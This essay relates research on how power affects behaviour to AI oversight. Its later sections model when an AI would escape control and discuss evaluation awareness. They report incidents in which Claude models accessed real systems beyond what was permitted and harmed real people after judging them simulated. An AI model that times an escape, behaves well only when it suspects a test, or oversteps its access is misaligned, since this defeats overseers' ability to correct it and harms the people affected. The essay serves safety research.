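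The analysis sorted behaviour into the two types that approach-inhibition theory describes. Approach included speaking up, innovating, taking risks and cheating, while inhibition included silence, withdrawal and obedience. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

| Type of power | Approach behaviour | Inhibited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.09 (39 results) | 0.09 (5 results) |
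| Subjective | 0.23 (154 results) | −0.16 (63 results) |

In Wei and Jiao's analysis, subjective power accounted for 89% of the explained variance in approach behaviour and objective power for 11%. For inhibited behaviour, the split was 66% to 34%. Their correlations imply that the two types of power together explain only about 4% of the variance in either kind of behaviour, so the first split alone doesn't show that feeling powerful matters eight times as much as being powerful.

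The comparison is also uneven. Many of the subjective results come from surveys in which the same person reports how powerful she feels and how often she speaks up. Someone with a high opinion of herself may rate herself highly on both. Measures of objective power usually come from job titles or company records, which don't share this bias but are often crude.

Coding every role-play as subjective also puts an experiment in which the manager really controls a bonus in the same category as essays that change nobody's position. We therefore can't use the 89% to tell whether real control in an experiment has a larger or smaller effect than recalling an experience of power.

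The correlation between felt and structural power was 0.42 after correction, based on nine results and 2,404 people, so structural power predicts less than a fifth of the variation in felt power. This is a good deal weaker than Körner and colleagues' argument suggests, which is that the two usually go together closely enough for results about one to apply to the other.

Wei and Jiao then used the correlations to estimate how rank might affect behaviour. Higher rank was associated with more approach behaviour, almost entirely through feeling powerful. But among people who felt equally powerful, those with higher rank showed more inhibited behaviour (a standardized coefficient of 0.17). Wei and Jiao suggest that people who don't notice their own power behave like people who have none.

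Wei and Jiao's category of inhibited behaviour also includes helping, donating, trusting and making sacrifices as a leader. A more ordinary explanation, then, is that senior people may help their colleagues more because helping is part of their job, and it would be strange to call them inhibited for doing it. The correlation between rank and inhibited behaviour is also based on only five results. Wei and Jiao calculate that about 15 unpublished studies with no effect would make it non-significant, well short of the 35 that their own standard requires.

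### Whether emotion carries the effect

In the largest meta-analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues combined 1,712 effects from 813 samples and 269,534 people. The results supported the theory overall. Power had stronger associations with approach outcomes, such as good moods and attention to rewards, than with inhibition outcomes, such as bad moods and attention to threats. It was related to behaviour mainly through emotion, but also through attention and thought.

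*Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, restates one of these findings as a claim that feeling powerful pushes people towards action more than feeling powerless pushes them towards caution. That claim is slightly different because, without a neutral group, a strong association between power and approach could come entirely from powerless people being less eager to pursue rewards than everyone else.

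Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever people were already inclined to do. W. P. Carey School of Business lists helping and speaking up among the behaviours it strengthens, alongside aggression and sexual harassment. Wei and Jiao instead group helping with the behaviour that power is supposed to reduce. Researchers who test the same theory therefore disagree about what it predicts for helping, one of the most studied outcomes.

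Emotional effects could be used to argue either for or against the view that the procedures capture the same thing. In Keltner and colleagues' theory, power makes people feel good, so emotion is a legitimate part of how power works. If an essay and a promotion both cheer people up, and this makes them bolder, then the two procedures affect behavior through the same mechanism. But a happy memory can cheer someone up without involving power, and a critic could say that emotion explains so much because researchers keep choosing procedures with emotional side effects.

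Experimenters could test this by adding a group that recalls an equally happy event in which nobody had power. If that group becomes just as bold, the essay's effect comes from the happiness of the memory. The same test is harder to run for a promotion, since it is difficult to imagine an equally welcome event at work that brings neither power nor status.

### One effect from two causes

Two schools could both raise their average maths mark by ten points, one by hiring better teachers and the other because somebody leaked the exam paper. A meta-analysis of exam results would find no difference between the two methods, and adding more schools would only confirm that result. To tell the causes apart, somebody has to change a condition that matters to only one of them. If the examiners set a new paper at the last minute, the well-taught pupils will keep most of their gains, while the pupils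 who relied on the leak will lose theirs.

The similar averages for recall and role-play in Zhu and colleagues' table don't show that the two procedures capture the same thing. Writing a recall essay might reduce helping because it reminds people of times when they put themselves first, while playing a manager might reduce it by the same amount because the manager is busy. If so, reducing the workload would restore helping only in the role-play.

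Lammers and colleagues found that recalling power has little effect when the memories are hard to retrieve. A participant who allocates resources doesn't need to remember anything, so this difficulty can't reduce her power. At least part of what happens in the recall task is therefore specific to recalling.

If both procedures have their effect by improving mood, then cheering up all participants, say with a small unexpected gift, should shrink the gap between the powerful and the powerless after both the essay and the allocation. If the gap shrinks only after the essay, the procedures work differently, even if their original effects were the same size.

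### The case for one construct

Every procedure has its own weakness. Participants can easily guess the purpose of the essay task, being assigned the role of manager is a compliment, and executives may have been ambitious before they had power. If such different methods keep giving the same result, their separate weaknesses are unlikely to explain it, and the element they share is power. Galinsky and colleagues relied on this logic when they followed an experiment in which managers took a card at blackjack with one in which essay writers switched off a fan.

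In the most convincing version of this view, a procedure changes someone's behaviour only if it makes her feel powerful, whether it gives her a title or a budget or asks her to recall having power. That would explain why Khademi and colleagues' allocators and essay writers reported similar feelings, and why rank in Wei and Jiao's data was related to approach behaviour only through felt power. It would also make the recall task very useful, because researchers could use it to make people feel powerful in five minutes without changing their actual rank.

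If this view is right, a change in felt power as large as the one in Khademi and colleagues' pretests should increase approach behaviour, which includes risk-taking. Wei and Jiao's correlation between subjective power and approach behaviour implies an increase of very roughly 0.2 standard deviations. But the 95% intervals for the balloons and the lottery reach only to about 0.12, so an increase of 0.2 is unlikely. Either felt power doesn't drive this kind of behaviour, or the survey correlation overstates its importance. Khademi and colleagues note that several earlier experiments with real stakes also found no overall effect of power on risk-taking.

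A defender of felt power could answer that risk-taking is a poor choice of outcome, and that people may say they feel powerful without feeling it. The second reply is reasonable, but if people's ratings don't show whether they feel powerful, then similar ratings can't show that an essay and an allocation produced the same feeling.

### The case for several

Tost's distinction between structural and psychological power suggests that "power" covers at least two things that often, but not always, occur together. A correlation of 0.42 fits this well. Many people feel more or less powerful than their seniority would suggest.

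Differences between rank and felt power matter if particular combinations of the two have effects of their own. *Ranking low, feeling high* (van Dijke, De Cremer and colleagues, 2018) argues that employees with low rank who nevertheless feel powerful are the ones who respond to fair treatment by helping others. If rank affected people only by making them feel powerful, it would make no difference to how employees who felt equally powerful responded to fairness.

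When someone has real power, other people also have to live with that person's decisions, and recalling a past experience of power can't reproduce this. Tost and Johnson's theory depends on these consequences for others, and so do the payoff games, in which a leader can actually take her followers' money.

The evidence for this view is weaker than the argument for it. Tost and Johnson's comparison does not adequately rule out chance, Wei and Jiao had only five results for rank and inhibited behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues found no overall difference between procedures. Still, I think the better working assumption is that the procedures capture several constructs, because wrongly combining them would be the worse mistake. Keeping essays and allocations apart will lead to some unnecessary experiments if the two are equivalent, but if they are not, researchers who combine them will use results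 from people who never had power to make predictions about people who do.

The most useful next experiment would vary felt power and resource control at once. Half the participants would get real control over other people's pay. Within each half, some would write about having power and others about an equally pleasant event without it. Everyone would then face the same paid gamble and the same anonymous request for help from a stranger. If felt power is all that matters, participants who feel equally powerful should behave alike, whether that feeling came from the essay or from real control. If those with real control still behave differently, control must also affect behavior in some other way.

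## Which procedure resembles an AI system that could escape oversight

Suppose a company has supervised an AI system closely for a year. The system has behaved well, but it had no way to stop its operators from retraining it or switching it off. The company then gives it more access, and it acquires an escape option, a course of action with a real chance of ending its overseers' ability to correct it. It now has power in the same sense as the leaders in the payoff games, because it partly controls an outcome that other people care about. Some of the procedures used in psychology and economics reproduce more of this situation than others, though none were designed for that purpose.

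### Good behaviour without an escape option

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* discusses an extreme version of this situation. It considers the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. The phrase "first critical try", which also appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, refers to something people must get right the first time because they can't learn from failing at it. An escape option may be much more modest, since a system could stop its own operators from correcting it and still pose no threat to humanity. But both cases raise the same difficulty about evidence.

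Engineers sometimes get complicated things right on the first try, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to learn from. Carlsmith thinks much of the concern about AI is that developers can't do this with AI systems. To be safe, a test has to leave out any real option to escape.

Others are more optimistic, and *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several of their replies. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks adds that AI systems may behave deceptively before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to fix the problem. Carlsmith also accepts that developers could catch a system attempting to take over and learn from that.

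These replies work best for systems that overrate their chances or lose little by failing, because such systems will try to escape oversight too early and reveal themselves. If a system instead waits until it would probably succeed, its developers will have no early failure to study.

### When escaping beats complying

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a system attempts a takeover only if it chooses plans by predicting their outcomes, has motivations that give it some reason to want power, and estimates that the attempt has a realistic chance of success. Carlsmith allows readers to substitute other forms of power-seeking for takeover, so the same reasoning covers an escape from oversight.

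We can turn this into a simple rule. Let C be the value the system places on complying, S the value of a successful escape and F the value of a failed one, with S above F. "Value" here means only how strongly an outcome attracts the system's choices, whether or not the system feels anything. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. The system prefers to escape when this exceeds C:

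pS + (1 − p)F > C, or equivalently p > (C − F)/(S − F)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold. If C is 50, S is 100 and F is 0, the threshold is 0.5. When the chance of success is 0.1, an attempt is worth 10 and the system complies. When the chance rises to 0.7, an attempt is worth 70 and the system tries to escape, even though its values have not changed.

Now suppose S is only 20, because the system prefers that people be able to correct it. The threshold is then 2.5. Since no probability can exceed 1, this system never tries to escape, however easy escaping becomes.

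The table adds two more cases. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these values for a real system.

| System | C | S | F | Threshold | Chance of 0.1 | Chance of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains a lot by escaping | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | Complies | Tries to escape |
| Prefers to remain correctable | 50 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 | Complies | Complies |
| Loses heavily by failing | 50 | 100 | −100 | 0.75 | Complies | Complies |
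| Loses little by failing | 50 | 100 | 45 | 0.09 | Tries to escape | Tries to escape |

The last system is the kind that Christiano and Marks hope to learn from. It makes an attempt even when it will probably fail, so its developers find out early. The other three behave identically when the chance of success is 0.1. If developers are 90% confident that they have the second system rather than the first, a thousand days of good behaviour should leave them still 90% confident, because both systems would have behaved well every day.

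Harsher consequences for failure don't remove the problem either, since the third system complies when its chance of escape is 0.7 but would try at 0.8. The rule also doesn't account for waiting. A system with a 0.6 chance of escaping today may comply only because it expects a 0.9 chance next month.

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours lists an obvious objection in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*: if this argument is right, why aren't all capable humans dangerously power-seeking? The rule allows two answers. Perhaps most people would not enjoy ruling others by force, so their S is low, or perhaps they would enjoy it but have no realistic chance of doing it. Few people get such a chance, so we can't tell from most people's restraint which answer is right.

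So far only the system's options have changed, but gaining power might change its dispositions too. Suppose a system starts with an S of 40. Its threshold is then 1.25, so it would never try. If gaining power raised S to 80, the threshold would fall to 0.625, and the system would try at 0.7. The payoff games' model of a leader's choice describes this kind of change, since in that model power makes breaking a norm less uncomfortable.

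A language model's dispositions could change without further training, because its behaviour depends on the text in its current session as well as on its training. A model might respond differently to the same choice after processing several pages implying that it is now in charge.

### How the four procedures compare

| | Recall task | Role assignment | Payoff control | Measured rank | AI system with an escape option |
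|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the options real? | No | Sometimes | Yes, for small sums | Yes, sometimes for fortunes | Yes |
| Does the agent know of them? | There are none to know of | Yes, if she believes the experimenter | Yes, in detail | Mostly | Perhaps, but it has to estimate its chances |
| Granted or seized? | Neither | Granted | Granted | Granted, often after a contest | The option may be granted or accidental, but escaping seizes control |
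| Control over others or freedom from them? | Remembered control over others | Usually both | Mostly control over others | Control over others, often under scrutiny | Freedom first, control perhaps later |
| Can sanctions follow? | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, including prison | After a failure, but perhaps not after a success |
| Can others reverse the act? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the experimenter chooses to | Often | Perhaps not |

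Experimenters always grant power, whereas an AI system might get an escape option that nobody intended to give it. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude AI models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet.

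People could also hand control to AI systems deliberately. In a discussion of Carlsmith's framework, one participant distinguishes violent or unlawful takeovers from a lawful, peaceful one in which people voluntarily give AI systems control over time. Role assignment and payoff control are closer to the voluntary case, because the person in charge chooses to give someone power and the question is what the recipient does with it.

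Escaping oversight also starts with personal power, but most of the experiments gave participants social power. The two are only weakly related in people, so results about social power may not apply to personal power.

### Games with a chance of failure

Payoff control resembles the AI case in the most important respect, because it changes what participants can actually do. In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, leaders knew exactly what each option paid, and far more of them took money from their followers when the rules let them take more.

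But an attempt to take money in these games always succeeded, so p was 1 throughout, and the extra option raised S. When an AI system becomes more capable or receives wider access, p is the value most likely to rise. The games therefore show how people respond to a larger prize, but not how they respond to a better chance of winning the same prize.

An experimenter could test this fairly cheaply. Each leader would earn $5 if she paid her followers the agreed amount. She could instead try to take $10, some of it from them, but would earn nothing if the attempt failed. Before playing, she would say whether she would try at a 10% chance of success, at 20%, and so on up to 100%. A leader who cared only about her average earnings would start saying yes at just over 50%, while one who would never take her followers' money would say no at every chance of success.

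Half the leaders would then control several other people's pay for a few rounds, and everyone would go through the original list again. The chances, prizes and victims would be the same, so if leaders who had held power now switched at lower chances than the rest, holding power would have changed how they choose. They might only have become more willing to gamble, which the experimenter could check by offering everyone the same gambles with their own money and nobody to harm.

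In Fehr and colleagues' experiment on delegation, principals often kept control of a decision when giving it up would have earned them more. An AI system that placed this kind of extra value on making its own decisions would have a higher S than its other goals would suggest, and it might be reluctant to return control that its developers had lent it. However, later work by Ferreira and colleagues suggests that the principals wanted to rely on themselves more than they wanted power over the agent.

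### Acting out a character

Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to behave like a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Role assignment becomes much more relevant if a model's behaviour depends on which character it is playing. That writing includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers and many about loyal servants, and a model that finds a way to escape oversight may continue whichever story its situation most resembles.

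Changing the job description of Joshi and Fast's human resources managers seemed to reverse the effect of power, so the details of a role could matter. Developers also write something like a job description for their AI systems. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave "consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted by the LessWrong user cheema, 2026, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Joshi and Fast's participants read about a job for a few minutes, whereas a developer can reinforce a character throughout training, so the developer's description may have a much stronger effect.

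Researchers have begun to run experiments such as the dictator game with language models, which makes the comparison easier to test. It is still an open question whether models inherit human responses to power along with human language.

Many of the participants who played managers in the Lego experiment may have taken a card because a bold choice seemed to suit the role. Similarly, an AI system that refrains from escaping because that suits an assistant may do so only while its situation seems to call for an assistant. That might change once the system could lock its operators out.

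The role experiments also differ from the AI case because the Lego manager becomes the boss with the experimenter's approval. An AI assistant starts out as the subordinate and would gain control by making its boss unable to give it orders. A closer experiment would tell one of the Lego builders, halfway through the task, that he could remove the manager and award himself the bonus.

### Ministers and generals

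Of the four kinds of research, only fieldwork on politicians and executives involves high stakes and severe penalties. A minister who is tempted to steal also has to estimate her chances of being caught, because no instruction sheet lists them. And she has held office long enough for any slow changes in her character to appear.

However, a corrupt minister usually remains subject to the police, the courts and the voters. A closer human case is a general who has obeyed the government for twenty years and then takes command of the only troops in the capital. The government may execute him if he attempts a coup and fails, but a successful coup would leave nobody able to punish him. His twenty years of obedience are weak evidence about what he'll do now, because for most of that time a coup would have been hopeless.

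Historians would struggle to learn how command changes a general by counting coups, because governments try to give commands to officers they trust. The generals who have the chance to attempt a coup are therefore not typical of the army. AI developers select in a similar way when they release only the systems that behave well in testing. This selection is useful if testing can separate systems that would escape from those that wouldn't. If both kinds comply whenever escape is hopeless, both will pass, and choosing those that passed will not reduce the chance of releasing one that would escape.

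### Confidence without an option

The recall task resembles the AI case least, because the AI problem starts when a system gains the option to escape oversight, and the task gives participants no new options. The closest equivalent would be telling a model that it is very powerful and then giving it an ordinary task, which would show little about what the model would do if it could really escape.

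The recall task might still be useful for one narrow purpose, which is studying when people misjudge their chances of success. Carlsmith assumes that an AI system estimates its chances reasonably well. In Lammers and colleagues' experiments, people who easily recalled having power became more confident. If feeling powerful leads someone to put her chances at 0.6 when they are really 0.3, she will attempt things she should not. An AI system that made the same mistake, with the threshold of 0.5 from the first example, would try to escape and would usually fail.

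That could be a relatively fortunate outcome because the AI system's developers would get a warning, though the attempt could still harm people.

### Nobody could overpower the experimenter

A sceptic could reasonably reject all four comparisons because the people studied had power over others but could not remove the authority above them, whereas an AI system with an escape option could. Every boss in the laboratory still answered to an experimenter, and even the politicians in the Indian studies faced another election.

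Human participants also decide independently of one another. When Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders more power, about a fifth of those who had endorsed restraint kept to it throughout. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model can't count on a similar fraction of them to show restraint, because the copies may all reason similarly and reach the same decision. This is one reason Carlsmith does not restrict the idea of a decisive advantage to a single AI agent that could take over alone.

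The mechanisms may also differ. Approach-inhibition theory relies on systems in the human brain, and the largest meta-analysis found that power was related to behaviour mainly through emotion. A language model might reproduce the behaviour, since people have written a great deal about it, but it would have to do so through a different mechanism. It also has no career or family to lose, and these matter a lot to a general deciding whether to attempt a coup.

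For these reasons, it is unwise to apply an effect size from students to an AI system. But a procedure can be useful without matching the AI case on every feature. Crash-test dummies are useful because they have roughly the weight and joints of a human body, even though they differ from it in other ways. A payoff game has the features needed to study how people respond when violating a norm becomes more profitable. No current procedure has those needed to study how someone behaves once nobody can correct her, and an ethical experiment could hardly supply them.

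### When the model suspects a test

Developers can approximate a real chance to escape oversight by giving an AI system an apparent one inside a controlled environment. But a model that suspects its developers are watching for bad behaviour may behave well for that reason. This is a version of the demand-effect problem, in which a student who guesses that an essay is supposed to make her bold may act boldly.

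The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). By comparison, at most 46% of people in any of Khademi and colleagues' groups picked the right hypothesis from a list. The two figures measure different things, though. A model that considers that it might be in a test can decide that it probably isn't, or decide that it is and behave no differently.

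Anthropic's audit tries to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator examines the model's internal activity in each test transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

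Looking inside the model matters because a model may suspect it is being tested without writing so, much as many of Khademi and colleagues' participants left their guesses out of their answers to the open question. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's interpretability tools suggested that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it.

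In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. A model might double-check a file because it suspects a test, which would hardly matter, or it might decide against a harmful act that it would otherwise have carried out.

Under the escape rule, a moderate suspicion of being tested could change what a system does. Suppose the system with a threshold of 0.5 and an apparent chance of success of 0.7 believes there is a probability q that the situation is a test, in which any attempt would fail and be as bad for it as a real failure. Its chance of really escaping is then 0.7 × (1 − q), which drops below 0.5 once q exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. The system could therefore comply even if it thinks a test is less likely than not.

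A system that holds back because it suspects a test would also hold back in real use if it couldn't tell the two apart. Test results mislead developers most when the system's suspicions are accurate, because it then complies in tests and escapes when it has a real chance. It would therefore help to know how often a system suspects a test during ordinary work as well as during tests.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model also had real internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

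Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

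Supervisors in Kipnis's experiment were deceived into believing that fictitious workers were real. Mythos 5 often made the opposite mistake and treated real people as fictitious. The incident is not an example of an escape, because Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, not to free itself from its overseers. But it shows that "this is only a test" can serve as an excuse, as it may have for students who took their followers' money because the experimenter had listed that option.

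In a deliberately weakened test environment, the newer Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

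A fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that training made the model less inclined to break the rules, or that the model got better at detecting when someone might be checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether a similar improvement in behavior from Mythos 5 to newer models came from improved training or from test awareness.

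Comparing transcripts in which a model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't would not show whether suspicion changes its behaviour, because unrealistic scenarios probably arouse more suspicion and may also differ in how tempting they are. Khademi and colleagues faced the same problem with participants who guessed their hypothesis, and relied on the variation in guessing that random assignment had produced. AI researchers could likewise randomly vary how much one scenario looks like a test to learn how suspicion affects the model's choices in that scenario. However, a model that recognized every version as a test would show no difference.

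Anthropic's risk ratings reflect some of this uncertainty. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already discussed the move from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged as a limitation that models might be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes, and warned that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. No safe test can fully reproduce the context of a real opportunity to escape.

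Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less credit in such cases. A shop assistant who steals from a till she says she thought was a prop has at least shown a willingness to take the money, and her excuse may be false. If she leaves the money alone because she has spotted a camera, her employer learns little about whether she would steal when unwatched.
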